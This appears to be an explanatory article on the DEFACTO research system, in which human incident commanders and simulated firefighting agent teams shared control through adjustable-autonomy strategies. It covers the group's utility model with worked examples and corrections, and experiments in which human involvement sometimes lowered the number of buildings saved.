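# Human commanders and simulated firefighting agent teams: when more human involvement lowers performance

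## How a human commander and a team of firefighting agents shared control

In 2005, researchers at the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University reported that simulated fire engines sometimes saved fewer buildings when a human volunteer helped direct them than when software directed them alone. With some volunteers, adding engines also lowered the number of buildings saved, although the software-only team kept improving as it grew.

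The volunteers used DEFACTO, a research system that connected a simulation of a burning city to a team of software agents and a screen for a human commander. In this field, an agent is a program that perceives a situation and acts in it, and each DEFACTO agent ran one simulated fire engine. The volunteer at the screen played the incident commander, the officer who directs the response to a fire or disaster. The outcome surprised the researchers, three of whom had worked on a 2003 project that concluded that a human always benefits an agent team. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues called that conclusion preliminary.

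### Adjustable autonomy

Adjustable autonomy means that control over a decision can move between agents and humans while the system runs. For instance, a fire engine's agent might usually choose which fire to fight, but refer the choice to the commander when it has no good option.

One reason to keep a human in the team is that a commander may have a view of the whole city and general knowledge that no agent has. Each engine's agent gathers information only about its own surroundings and has to request the rest from other agents. Schurr and colleagues gave a second reason: where a team of machines can cause physical, financial or psychological harm, humans must be allowed to make some decisions for moral or political reasons.

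Neither reason supports sending every decision to the commander. People take longer than software to decide and may not answer at all, and the fire can spread in the meantime. A commander with many open decisions also has less attention for each. A few years later, the same group stressed in *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) that it may be impossible to give the human a timely and accurate picture of what each agent sees, so a commander who understands the city as a whole can still give a particular engine a bad order.

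DEFACTO's method for passing decisions between humans and agents came from Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group at USC. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) described the system. Each researcher had an assistant named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch or volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday often had uncertain information about its user's location or intentions, so it had to decide when to ask.

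In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply. One Friday left colleagues sitting in a meeting while it waited for its absent user to respond. The researchers then added a rule that Friday should decide for itself after five minutes of silence. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock, it still made mistakes that the group considered dramatic. One Friday wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

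Scerri and colleagues attributed these failures to rigid designs. Earlier designs used various triggers for involving a person, such as high uncertainty or the risk that a mistake would do serious harm, but the choice was made only once, and the agent either acted or asked and waited. That may be tolerable when one person works with one assistant, but in a team, other members also depend on the answer, and any delay hurts them too.

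Their remedy was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who gets a decision first and who gets it next if no decision comes. *A* stands for the agent, *H* for the human, and a number in brackets for a time limit in minutes. Under H(5)A, the agent decides if the human hasn't done so within five minutes. A sequence can also include *D*, a step that changes the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision. For example, Friday could tell the other assistants that a meeting would start 15 minutes late, which annoyed the attendees a little but gave its user longer to reply. In the strategy ADAH, the agent tries to decide, postpones the meeting if it cannot, tries again, and only then asks its user.

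The five-minute rule that had canceled the weekly meeting was a strategy of this kind, H(5)A. Scerri and colleagues added a way to choose among sequences case by case. Their model compares strategies by how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to answer, how much the wait harms the team and how much harm a postponement does. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the group had Friday pick one with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a chain of actions whose results are uncertain. Friday could then avoid a risky decision when a delay would do little harm, or choose one long postponement over fifty short ones.

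The researchers reported that the new version behaved sensibly over many thousands of decisions. According to *Conflicts in teamwork* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2005), the system had 15 to 20 agents and ran continuously for nine months. Users also wanted a say in its decisions, and some wanted to be sure that particular decisions would always come to them. The researchers added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action.

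An incident commander at a fire faces many agents with many decisions open at once, whereas Friday, working in an office, dealt with one user about one decision. Decisions at a fire are also hard to postpone, because a meeting can start late but a fire keeps burning. None of the strategies that the group tested in DEFACTO includes a postponement (*D*) step.

### The system and its purpose

Nathan Schurr, Janusz Marecki, J.P. Lewis and Milind Tambe built DEFACTO (Demonstrating Effective Flexible Agent Coordination of Teams through Omnipresence) at USC with Paul Scerri of Carnegie Mellon. They were showing it to outsiders by November 2004. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the project through CREATE, a USC research center on the risks and economics of terrorism. The project was therefore built around a terrorist attack that worried the Los Angeles Fire Department, in which someone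 fires a shoulder-launched missile at an airliner approaching Los Angeles International Airport, and the plane crashes in the city and starts fires in several places.

The researchers intended DEFACTO for two uses, training and real emergencies. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005), in *The DEFACTO System*, presented it as a training tool. The fire department trained its commanders by projecting a picture of a disaster on a screen while firefighters at the back of the room, taken off their normal duties for the day, acted out the crews over the radio. Agents could play those crews instead, allowing larger and more detailed exercises with fewer people. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues also stressed training and the close cooperation with the fire department in *DEFACTO*, a short description for a conference demonstration. *The Future of Disaster Response* presents the same system as a prototype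 for real emergencies, in which agents on board the vehicles would plan routes and even choose which fire to fight.

The meaning of the results depends on the agents' role. If the agents stand in for human crews in a training exercise, a commander who lowers the team's performance has found something to practice, and Schurr and colleagues cited their results as a sign that DEFACTO could challenge trainees. If the agents are the actual crews, the same result is a fault in the team's design.

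### The burning city

The group simulated the disaster with RoboCup Rescue, an existing simulator that grew out of Japanese research after the 1995 Kobe earthquake and is used mainly for a programming competition. RoboCup Rescue's *Agent Simulation* page lists separate simulators for fires, collapsing buildings and blockages, and agents for fire brigades, ambulance teams, police and civilians. Competitors write the strategies of the rescue agents, and the organizers supply the rest of the city. DEFACTO took the place of a competitor's program, and its agents drove the fire engines.

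The group used two maps, a dense city block from Kobe and the more open USC campus. Several buildings are on fire at the start, and the aim is to save as many buildings as possible. The fire engines can search the city and try to put out the fires they find. An uncontained fire quickly spreads to neighboring buildings. A slow decision therefore does more damage than the loss of one building, because the engines may soon have two or three fires to fight instead of one.

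### Proxies, plans and tokens

Each fire engine had its own proxy, a program that represents one team member in its dealings with the others. The proxies ran on Machinetta, a free software package that Scerri and others had developed earlier for teams of robots, agents and people. A Machinetta proxy has five parts. The first exchanges messages with other proxies, the second communicates with the team member, and the third stores the proxy's current beliefs about the world. The fourth works out how to coordinate with the team. The fifth handles adjustable autonomy by determining whether the proxy makes a decision itself or refers it to someone else. These parts affect one another only through the stored beliefs, so the researchers could replace the rules for adjustable autonomy without changing the coordination software.

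The proxies coordinate a set of team plans. A plan for fighting a fire might divide the job into roles such as checking for civilians, turning off the gas and power, and spraying water, with constraints on their order. The software stores templates for these plans and starts a new copy of one when its conditions are met, so a large team usually has many plans under way at once. The plans don't specify which team members will fill the roles or what messages they will have to exchange, so the proxies work out both.

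The proxies assign tasks by passing tokens. A token is a message that represents one task, and the proxy holding it must either take the task or pass the token on. Schurr and colleagues published the procedure below.

1. The first proxy to receive the token works out a threshold, the minimum capability an engine should have for this task. The threshold then travels with the token.
2. Each proxy that receives the token compares the threshold with the capability of its own engine. If the engine falls short, the proxy passes the token on.
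3. If the engine is capable enough, the proxy provisionally accepts the task and checks whether the engine has the resources for everything it has now taken on.
4. If it has not, the proxy keeps the tasks that make the best use of the engine's capabilities, and sends out the others as new tokens.

An engine's capability to fight a fire depends largely on where the engine is. All fire engines can put out fires, but Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues (2004) noted in *Allocating Roles in Extreme Teams* that how quickly a firefighter can put out a particular fire depends on the distance to it at the start. Suppose a token for a fire in the north of the city has a threshold of 0.6. An engine in the far south has a capability of 0.3, so its proxy passes the token on. An engine two streets from the fire has a capability of 0.8 and accepts. If that engine already has another fire to fight and cannot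 manage both, its proxy keeps the one it is better placed for and passes on the token for the other.

The procedure uses no central dispatcher, and no proxy needs the locations of all the engines. As a result, a token may visit several engines before it reaches a suitable one. The procedure also has no step for removing a token, so a task that nobody can take keeps circulating.

### What the commander sees

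The commander's interface, the Omni-Viewer, has two modes. Allocation mode shows events in the city on a flat map as they unfold, next to a list of the tasks that the agents have transferred to the commander. In this mode, the commander can allocate fire engines to fires. Navigation mode shows the same events in three dimensions. The commander can walk around at street level and look at the scene from the position of a particular engine. The "omnipresence" in the system's name refers to this ability, which was meant to give the commander some of the local knowledge that a map leaves out. The group made its model of the USC campus in two days from laser measurements of the terrain.

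The researchers tested the 3D view separately. In the runs that compared ways of sharing control, the volunteers acting as commanders had only the map and the list, because the researchers did not want differences in people's skill at moving through a 3D world to affect the results. These volunteers therefore lacked the tool designed to make up for a commander's distance from the scene.

### Four strategies and one fire

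For DEFACTO, the group extended transfer-of-control strategies from a single agent to a team, so that the whole agent team holds a decision or passes it on. *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) gives the example A_TH1H2, in which the agent team (A_T) tries to decide first, then one human (H1), then another (H2). The experiments compared four strategies with a single commander.

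| Strategy | Who gets the decision first | Who gets it next |
|---|---|---|
| A_T | The whole agent team | Nobody |
| H | The commander | Nobody |
| AH | A single agent | The commander |
| A_TH | The whole agent team | The commander |

Suppose fire spreads to a warehouse. Engine 1 is close by and detects it, but is busy with the building next door. Engine 2 is three streets away and idle. Engines 3 and 4 are working on the other side of the city.

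Under A_T, the warehouse fire becomes a team task, represented by a token that the engines' proxies can pass to one another. Engine 1's proxy cannot fit the task in and passes the token on. Engine 2's proxy accepts it, and Engine 2 drives to the warehouse. The commander is not involved. If Engine 2 had also been busy, the proxies would have kept passing the token until an engine had room for the task, while the warehouse continued to burn.

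Under H, the agents immediately put the warehouse on the commander's list, and only the commander may assign engines to it. A good commander might see on the map that the warehouse stands beside a row of other buildings and send two engines. But if the commander is looking at another part of the city, or has ten other fires on the list, no engine goes. Even if Engine 2 is idle three streets away, its proxy has no authority to take the task.

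Under AH, Engine 1's agent gets the first chance at the task, and it acts as an individual. It cannot deal with the warehouse immediately, so it passes the task to the commander without asking Engine 2. If the commander overlooks the task, the warehouse burns. Otherwise, the commander may well choose Engine 2. The software would have made the same choice under A_T, but sooner and without using the commander's attention.

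Under A_TH, Engine 1's proxy first passes the task to its teammates, and Engine 2 takes it. The task would reach the commander's list only if none of the four engines took it.

AH and A_TH differ in how many engines the software tries before it passes a task to the commander. Under AH, one busy engine is enough to bring the commander in, even when another engine is free. Under A_TH, the commander gets a task only after the whole team has failed to take it on. The designers meant A_TH to lighten the commander's load considerably, and for a fire like this one it does. But a task that does reach the commander under A_TH arrives late, after the token has been around the team, and is likely to be hard, since either no engine is free or none is well placed. AH sends the commander more tasks, but sends them sooner, while there may still be an easy answer. In some of the volunteers' runs, AH saved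 more buildings than A_TH, which surprised the researchers.

In all three strategies that involve the commander, control ends with the commander. None includes the step that H(5)A had in the office, where the agent takes the decision back if the human has not answered in time. The framework allowed such a step. Schurr and colleagues mentioned strategies such as AHA for single agents, and wrote that a team-level strategy could transfer control from a human to an agent team. They did not include one in these runs, so a fire passed to an inattentive commander had no other way of being assigned an engine. The runs therefore compare teams that never consult a human with teams that wait for an answer once they have consulted one, and this covers only part of what adjustable autonomy allows.

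The researchers' larger aim was for the agents to choose among strategies as the situation changed, so that the team could limit the commander's involvement or, in extreme cases, remove the commander altogether. Each proxy had all the strategies available to it. To choose well, the team would need to estimate, before the fires spread, how much a particular commander was likely to contribute.

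## The formal model of when a human helps a team

In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr and colleagues proposed a mathematical model to estimate how much a commander will contribute. The model scores each strategy using the size of the team, the number of tasks and a few numbers describing the commander, and the team can then pick the strategy with the highest score. It builds on Scerri and colleagues' model for Electric Elves, which dealt with one decision at a time.

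### A single decision

In the single-decision model, a decision is worth its quality minus the cost of having waited for it. The expected quality, EQ, is an ordinary expected value: the probability of each possible decision, multiplied by the good or harm it would do. The cost of waiting until time t is W(t). It never falls as time passes, and it stops rising at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. Since nobody knows exactly when a person will answer, the model also needs P(t), the probability that the answer comes at time t. (Strictly, P(t) is a probability density, because time is continuous.) The expected utility of a strategy, EU, is the average over all the times at which an answer might come:

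EU = ∫ P(t) × (EQ(t) − W(t)) dt

An agent that can decide immediately needs no integral, and its expected utility is just EQ(0) − W(0). If a strategy has several stages, each stage has its own term, with the response times and decision quality of whoever is in control. For a strategy like H(5)A, where the agent takes over after a time limit L, the formula is:

EU = ∫ from 0 to L of P(t) × (EQ_H(t) − W(t)) dt + (chance of no answer by L) × (EQ_A(L) − W(L))

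This example uses made-up numbers. Friday, the software assistant, has to decide whether its user will attend a meeting. Friday's own guess is worth 6 points and the user's answer is worth 20. Each minute of waiting subtracts one point, up to a maximum of 30. The user has a 60% chance of answering after two minutes and a 40% chance of answering only after an hour.

- If Friday decides at once, the expected utility is 6.
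- If Friday waits however long it takes, it is 0.6 × (20 − 2) + 0.4 × (20 − 30) = 6.8.
- Under H(5)A, it is 0.6 × (20 − 2) + 0.4 × (6 − 5) = 11.2.

Asking the user is barely better than guessing, but asking with a time limit is much better than either. The team gets the user's good answer if it comes quickly and otherwise avoids most of the harm from waiting. Scerri and colleagues noted that one can find the best time limit by differentiating the expected utility to find where it stops rising.

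Postponing a meeting carries a fixed penalty, but it returns the penalty for waiting to an earlier, lower level. After a 15-minute delay, the group faces the small penalty for being undecided 15 minutes before the meeting, instead of the large one for being undecided with everyone in the room. Scerri and colleagues compared waiting for the user (H) with asking the user, postponing, and then letting the agent decide (H*D*A). Assuming constant decision quality and an exponentially rising penalty for waiting, they found that neither strategy was always better. The result depended on how slowly the user replied and how fast the penalty rose.

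### From one decision to a team

Schurr and colleagues extended the model to many agents and tasks. They simplified it by treating all the agents as identical and leaving out postponements. The team model has eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG | Number of agents, here fire engines |
| Δ | Number of tasks at the start |
| T | Number of time steps in the run |
| EQ | Quality of a decision made by an agent |
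| EQ_H | Quality of a decision made by the commander |
| t_H | The time step at which the commander starts to direct engines |
| AG_H | Effective agents: how many engines the commander can keep usefully employed |
| B | The ceiling that AG_H approaches as the team grows |

The derivation starts with the integral for one agent and one task. Schurr and colleagues divided time into T steps, which turns the integral into a sum, and then added up over all tasks and agents. The result has a term for every combination of agent, task and step, weighted by the probability that the agent performs that task in that step. This sum simplifies under the assumptions that all agents decide equally well on every task and that each agent performs exactly one task per step. Each agent's probabilities in a given step then add up to 1, and the team gains AG × EQ per step.

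For the waiting costs, the team loses one point in every step for each task that is still unfinished. After t steps the agents have finished AG × t tasks, so Δ − AG × t remain. Multiplied out, the formula for the software-only team is:

EU(A_T) = sum from t = 1 to T of [AG × EQ − (Δ − AG × t)]

The team model simplifies the effects of delay in two ways. The penalty for waiting rises in a straight line, by one point per task per step, whereas in the single-decision model it could take any shape, such as rising slowly at first and then steeply. The number of tasks is also fixed at the start, although spreading fires in the simulator create new ones. The model therefore probably understates the harm that delay does in a burning city.

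### How the commander differs from the agents

Schurr and colleagues assumed that a human commander is more likely than the agents to make good strategic decisions, so EQ_H is higher than EQ. If involving the commander lowers the score in the model, the cause has to be delay or engines that the commander leaves unused, rather than worse judgment.

The delay comes from t_H, because the commander contributes nothing before that step. Under strategy H, where only the commander may assign engines, the whole team is idle for the first t_H − 1 steps and loses Δ points in each. The team model assumes that the commander always answers and has a single response time, known in advance, whereas the single-decision model allowed a full range of response times, including very late ones. In RIAACT, Schurr and colleagues later returned to treating the duration of human actions as uncertain.

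In the model, AG_H accounts for the unused engines. Schurr and colleagues hypothesized that a person cannot control every agent in a large team and will concentrate on a smaller group. As the team grows, AG_H approaches a ceiling, B, that reflects the person's mental limits. They gave no formula for AG_H, but they required it to stay below both B and AG, and to approach AG if B grows without limit, because a commander with no mental limits could use the whole team.

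Putting these assumptions into the team formula gives the score for H:

EU(H) = sum from t = t_H to T of [AG_H × EQ_H − (Δ − AG_H × (t − t_H))] − Δ × (t_H − 1)

The last term is the loss during the steps before the commander gets going. For A_TH, in which the agent team has the first try, the agents fill those steps with work of their own:

EU(A_TH) = sum from t = 1 to t_H − 1 of [AG × EQ − (Δ − AG × t)] + sum from t = t_H to T of [AG_H × EQ_H − (Δ − AG − AG_H × (t − t_H))]

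There is no formula for AH, the strategy in which a single busy engine passes its task straight to the commander.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 60 tasks and 6 time steps. An agent's decision is worth 5 points, the commander's is worth 20, and the commander starts in step 2. One simple function for AG_H that meets all three conditions is B × AG / (B + AG). Schurr and colleagues did not propose this function, and it is only an illustration. With B = 6, a commander with 4 engines effectively uses 24/10 = 2.4 of them, and a commander with 10 engines effectively uses 60/16 = 3.75.

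With 4 engines under A_T, the team earns 4 × 5 = 20 points in the first step and leaves 56 tasks unfinished, for a net score of −36. After the second step, 52 tasks remain and the net score for that step is −32. The net scores for the remaining steps are −28, −24, −20 and −16, for a total of −156 across all steps.

Under H, the team does nothing in the first step and loses 60 points. From the second step on, the commander earns 2.4 × 20 = 48 points per step. The waiting penalty starts at 60 and falls by 2.4 per step, so the remaining five steps score −12, −9.6, −7.2, −4.8 and −2.4. Including the first step, the total is −96. The commander wastes a step and uses little more than half the engines, but still scores 60 points more than the software because each decision is worth four times as much.

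A_TH does better than both. The agents score −36 in the first step, as under A_T. The commander then starts with 56 tasks instead of 60, and the remaining steps add −16, for a total of −52.

The same arithmetic for larger teams gives the following scores. They have no natural unit, so only the comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Engines (AG) | Effective engines (AG_H) | A_T | H | A_TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
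| 4 | 2.4 | −156 | −96 | −52 |
| 7 | 3.2 | −3 | −4.6 | 72.4 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 150 | 52.5 | 162.5 |
| 11 | 3.9 | 201 | 67.1 | 188.1 |

With 10 engines the order of A_T and H has reversed, and the lead of A_TH over A_T has shrunk from 104 points to 12.5. To see why, it helps to collect the terms. For these numbers the three formulas reduce to:

- A_T = 51 × AG − 360
- H = 110 × AG_H − 360
- A_TH = 11 × AG + 110 × AG_H − 360

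The 360 is the team's loss if nobody acts (60 tasks times 6 steps). Over the whole run, an engine under its own agent adds 51 points, and an engine that the commander uses effectively adds 110, even allowing for the late start. The commander therefore does better than the software when 110 × AG_H is more than 51 × AG, which requires using more than about 46% of the engines effectively. This commander effectively uses 60% of the engines when there are 4, but only 37.5% when there are 10. The commander is no less capable with 10 engines, but each additional engine adds the full 51 points to the software-only team and only a fraction of 110 points to the commander's team.

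By these formulas, A_T overtakes H at 7 engines. It overtakes the mixed strategy, A_TH, only at 11, because the agents in A_TH do useful work before the commander starts. A_TH needs the commander to use only about 36% of the engines.

### Four kinds of commander

Schurr and colleagues plotted each strategy's score for teams of 2 to 10 agents and for four commanders, one for each combination of low or high decision quality (EQ_H) and a low or high ceiling (B). For the commander who was high on both, the scores of the strategies that involve a human rose at first, then flattened out and fell below that of A_T as the team grew. The researchers expected this pattern because it agreed with earlier results. A higher EQ_H made the scores rise more steeply while the team was small. A higher B let them keep rising up to larger team sizes before they flattened out and fell below the score of A_T.

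The worked example shows the same pattern. The table below uses 12 points for low quality and 20 for high quality, and 6 engines for the low ceiling and 12 for the high ceiling. Everything else is unchanged.

| Commander | A_T beats H from | A_T beats A_TH from |
|---|---|---|
| Low EQ_H, low B | 3 engines | 5 engines |
| High EQ_H, low B | 7 engines | 11 engines |
| Low EQ_H, high B | 5 engines | 10 engines |
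| High EQ_H, high B | 14 engines | 22 engines |

With this function for AG_H, the team size at which the software matches the commander is proportional to B, the number of engines the commander can handle, apart from rounding to whole engines. Doubling B doubles the largest team size at which the commander is worth involving. Better judgment also raises that size, but if B is low, the software outperforms even a commander with excellent judgment at a fairly small team size.

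If the model is right, whether a human helps depends on the team. The same person could help a team of 5 engines but hinder a team of 15.

### Problems with the equations

The formula for A_TH differs from DEFACTO in how tasks reach the commander. In DEFACTO, the agents kept taking tasks throughout the run, and the commander received only the tasks that no engine had accepted. In the formula, every task moves to the commander at step t_H, and from then on only the commander's effective engines work. In the example with 10 engines, 6.25 of them stand idle for five of the six steps. If those spare engines kept working under their own agents, the team would score 381.25 instead of 162.5, compared with 150 for the software alone. The prediction that large teams do better without the commander than under A_TH therefore depends on assuming that spare engines stand idle when they could be working.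 That assumption is fairer for H, because under H no engine may take a task by itself.

The formula also goes wrong when the team runs out of work. The number of unfinished tasks, Δ − AG × t, becomes negative once the engines could have done more tasks than there were, and subtracting a negative number adds points. With 20 engines, the 60 tasks are finished after three steps. For the remaining three steps, the formula gives −20, −40 and −60 unfinished tasks, so the waiting penalty becomes a bonus of 120 points. The team also keeps earning 100 points per step for decisions about tasks that no longer exist. It scores 660, but would score 240 if both the penalty and the earnings stopped when the work did.

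In the worked example this problem begins at 11 engines, which is also where A_T overtakes A_TH. Stopping the penalty at zero leaves A_T slightly ahead, at 195 to 188. But if the team also earns points only for the 60 real tasks, A_T drops to 165, and A_TH stays ahead for every larger team up to 60 engines, when the agents can clear everything in the first step. A_T still overtakes H at 7 engines. For the commander with high quality and a high ceiling, however, the correction removes both crossovers. Schurr and colleagues did not give the numbers behind their graphs, so it is unclear whether the crossovers they plotted have the same problem.

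The A_TH formula also miscounts the tasks left when the commander starts. The agents work alone for t_H − 1 steps and finish AG tasks in each, but the formula subtracts AG only once. That is correct only when t_H = 2, as in the example. Suppose the commander of 10 engines starts in step 4 instead. By then the agents have finished 30 tasks and 30 remain, but the formula uses 50. A_TH therefore scores 116.25, which is worse than the 150 for A_T. With the right number of tasks, A_TH scores 176.25 and is the better choice, so a team relying on the published formula would wrongly exclude the slow commander.

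The model also has a smaller inconsistency in its timing. Under A_T, it subtracts a task from the total in the same step that an engine completes it, but under the commander it does so one step later. Using the same timing for both raises each crossover in the example by one engine, from 7 to 8 and from 11 to 12.

These are mostly bookkeeping errors that could be fixed without giving up the basic idea. The assumption that EQ_H stays the same however many engines the commander has is more serious. In *The DEFACTO System*, Schurr and colleagues said their crucial predictions were that AG_H rises steadily and EQ_H stays constant as the team grows. If both hold, adding engines brings smaller and smaller gains but can never lower the score of any strategy in the model. The model therefore allows for one of the project's two surprising results, that a team can do better without its commander, but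 rules out the other, that a commander can do worse with more engines. Some of the volunteers did do worse with more engines, and the records of their runs suggested that the quality of their decisions had fallen.

In the example, H scores −96 with 4 engines and −30 with 6, because AG_H rises from 2.4 to 3. If watching two more engines caused a modest fall in the value of the commander's decisions, from 20 points to below 15.6, the larger team would score lower. The model could produce this result if EQ_H depended on team size, but the researchers would then have to specify how quickly a person's judgment deteriorates as the team grows.

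### Using the model to choose a strategy

The group presented the model as a practical tool. In *Multiagent and Grid Systems*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) wrote that earlier work was limited by poor interfaces, rigid strategies and a lack of formal tools for analyzing interaction strategies. They offered DEFACTO's analysis tools as a way to predict how each strategy would perform and to choose among them. The group also described the tools as a way to predict the dangers of giving a rescue team one fixed strategy. This use is reasonable, since the model mainly shows that the best strategy changes with the size of the team and the skill of the commander.

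To use the model, the team needs the commander's numbers before the emergency. Schurr and colleagues suggested a short test in which the commander directs a small team of perhaps 4 agents under strategy H. The researchers would compare the result with that of A_T to estimate EQ_H, then decide whether to involve the same person with a larger team. The higher the estimate, the larger the team for which they would still consult the human.

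A single test of this kind cannot separate good judgment from the ability to handle many engines. The commander in the worked example, with EQ_H = 20 and B = 6, scores −96 with 4 engines. A second commander with weaker judgment but the ability to handle more engines, with EQ_H = 15.6 and B = 12, also scores −96. With 10 engines under H, the first scores 52.5 and the second scores 120. By the published formulas, A_T overtakes A_TH at 11 engines for the first commander and at 15 for the second, so the right strategy for a team of 12 would differ between them despite their identical test results. Testing each commander with at least two team sizes would help tell them apart, provided their judgment did not change with team size.

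## The experiment with three volunteers

Alongside the model, the researchers ran an experiment in which three volunteers each spent about nine hours learning the system and directing simulated fire engines. The researchers had reason to expect that the volunteers would help, because several of the researchers had put people in charge of a similar team two years earlier and the results had favored human involvement.

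### Fire chiefs in the earlier project

*A prototype infrastructure for distributed robot-agent-person teams* (Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues, 2003) described an earlier stage of the software that DEFACTO used. A companion report from the same group, *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate* (Scerri, Johnson and colleagues, 2003), outlined the setting, an imagined city after an earthquake. Agents drove up to ten fire trucks, and one person served as fire chief, helping to assign the trucks and prioritizing the fires. The group expected people to reason far better than the software and to have more information, but also warned against overwhelming them.

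In 2005, Schurr and colleagues summarized the 2003 paper as finding that a human always benefits an agent team. The paper's abstract contains only the weaker claim that people's skill at coordination can help a team.

The scores from those runs give some support to each version. In *Coordination Advice* (Schurr, Scerri and Tambe, 2004), three people played the fire chief, each after several practice runs. Each run lasted 50 minutes, divided into 100 steps of 30 seconds. The players had a map, which could be out of date, and a list of tasks that the fire engines had passed to the chief. Clicking on a task showed each engine's distance from the fire, water level and current job.

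The researchers varied the number of engines and how soon a task went to the chief. A setting called maxAsked controlled the timing, presumably as the share of the team that had to turn a task down before the chief got it. The chief got the task immediately at 0% and never at infinity. The scores below measure how much of the city burned, so lower is better. The standard deviations in brackets show how much the runs varied.

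| When the chief gets tasks | With 3 engines | With 10 engines |
|---|---|---|
| At once (0%) | 58 (3.56) | 52 (19.09) |
| After the engines have tried (100%) | 73 (16.97) | 42 (14.00) |
| Never (infinity) | 74 (0.71) | 73 (4.24) |

All four averages with a chief are better than the software's average for the same number of engines, which fits the claim that a human always helps. But one of the four is better by only one point, with a standard deviation of 17. The software-only averages may also come from very few runs. Two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.71 if their scores were one point apart, and 4.24 if they were six points apart.

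With 3 engines, the city did better when tasks went to the chief at once, but with 10 it did better when the engines tried first. Schurr and colleagues attributed the difference to the chief's workload. With 3 engines, the chief received about 400 tasks under either setting. With 10, sending tasks at once raised the number from 563 to 864 in their table, or to 716 in their text. They concluded that larger teams need a different way of involving people, so the idea that no single arrangement suits every team predates DEFACTO.

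They also wrote that the chief could help less as the number of agents grew, but in their results, the chief improved the score more with 10 engines than with 3. Compared with having no chief, giving the chief tasks immediately improved the score by 16 points with 3 engines and 21 with 10. Giving the chief tasks later improved it by 1 point with 3 engines and 31 with 10.

The software performed weakly on its own in these runs. Without a chief, seven additional engines improved the score by only one point, whereas the software-only team in DEFACTO kept saving more buildings as it grew. Better software, rather than worse commanders, may therefore explain part of the difference between the two experiments, though they cannot be compared directly because they were scored differently.

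By 2004 the group also had a case in which human advice did not help. Three advisors watched a simulation of 30 robots looking after 80 battery-powered sensors, which the robots had to carry to a charging station before the batteries ran out. An advisor could draw a rectangle on the map to raise or lower the priority of the sensors inside it. About 15 sensors died per run when the robots had no advice. Advice did not reduce the losses on average, and the team often did worse with it, though one advisor found a strategy that cut the losses to about 10.

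Schurr and colleagues concluded that people are often no better than agents at detailed decisions, but are good at choosing a team's general approach. They then tried giving general advice to a team of office assistants that was too busy to fill a role in a presentation. Seven agents exchanged 2,570 messages in five minutes without finding anyone. When a person told them to ignore the minimum capability required for the role, they filled it after 21 messages. This was an easy case because the researchers had designed the situation so that the advice would work.

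In DEFACTO, however, the volunteers went back to assigning individual engines to individual fires. The group had just found that people were no better than agents at similar detailed decisions, so its surprise at the DEFACTO results is a little hard to understand.

### Eighty-one runs

Each volunteer had to help a team of fire engines save a city, and every run began with the same fires and building damage. Schurr and colleagues tested the three strategies that involved the volunteer: H (volunteer only), AH (one agent, then the volunteer) and A_TH (the whole team, then the volunteer). They compared these with A_T, the team of agents working alone.

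After two hours of learning the system, each volunteer tried every strategy three times with each team size: 4, 6 and 10 engines. Each person completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, or six and three-quarter hours, for a total of 81 runs across the three volunteers.

The researchers counted the buildings saved and averaged the count over the three runs for each combination of strategy and team size, which gave nine averages per volunteer. They seem to have compared all three people with the same software-only averages, since they gave a single figure of 50 buildings for A_T with 4 engines, the only building count in their text. They presented the other results in charts with a scale from 0 to 300, without error bars or a table of values.

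The three volunteers did not have the 3D view, which the researchers tested separately by showing screenshots of it to 20 people who knew the USC campus. These people took an average of 29.3 seconds to find a particular building with the flat map and 17.1 seconds with the 3D view. They then assigned engines to two burning buildings using only the map, and 90% changed their assignments after seeing the scene in 3D.

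The 3D view might therefore have led the three volunteers to make different decisions, but the test doesn't show that those decisions were better, because the researchers did not run the simulated fires to see which assignments saved more buildings. All three volunteers also saw the map first, and some people will revise an answer whenever they see the problem a second time.

### What happened with each volunteer

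The table combines the outcomes that Schurr and colleagues described in words.

| | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Volunteer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 engines | Involving the human beat A_T | Involving the human beat A_T | Involving the human beat A_T |
| From 4 to 6 engines | No drop reported | AH and A_TH both fell | AH and A_TH both fell |
| 10 engines | A_T was best | A_T was apparently not best | A_T was best |

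With 4 engines, all three volunteers were useful. With each of them, the team also saved more buildings under A_TH than under H, so letting the agents try first was better than sending every decision to the person. In the earlier project, the smallest team had done better when the chief got tasks immediately. The agents may have improved since then, or one of the two results may have been luck.

Volunteer 1 fits the model from *The Future of Disaster Response* fairly well. The researchers reported no fall in this volunteer's results at 6 engines, but at 10 the software alone outperformed every strategy that involved the volunteer. The model predicts this pattern for a commander who can keep only a limited number of engines busy.

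With volunteer 2, the team saved fewer buildings under AH and A_TH when it had 6 engines than when it had 4. It recovered with 10 engines. At that size, the researchers named only volunteers 1 and 3 as people whom A_T outperformed under every strategy, so at least one strategy involving volunteer 2 seems to have matched or beaten the software. Removing volunteer 2 after the poor results with 6 engines might therefore have made the team of 10 worse.

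Both problems appeared with volunteer 3. AH did somewhat better than the software with 4 engines. Both AH and A_TH fell at 6, and AH was behind the software at 10. Two papers by Schurr and colleagues differ slightly about the result at 6. *The Future of Disaster Response* says AH was lower than A_T "at higher numbers of agents," which would include 6, while *The DEFACTO System* says this only about 10.

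The researchers drew four conclusions from these results. Involving a human does not always help, and neither does giving the human more engines. No strategy was best throughout. Complex team-level strategies can be useful, because A_TH beat H with the smallest team. The researchers qualified this last conclusion because AH, which is not a team-level strategy, sometimes beat A_TH.

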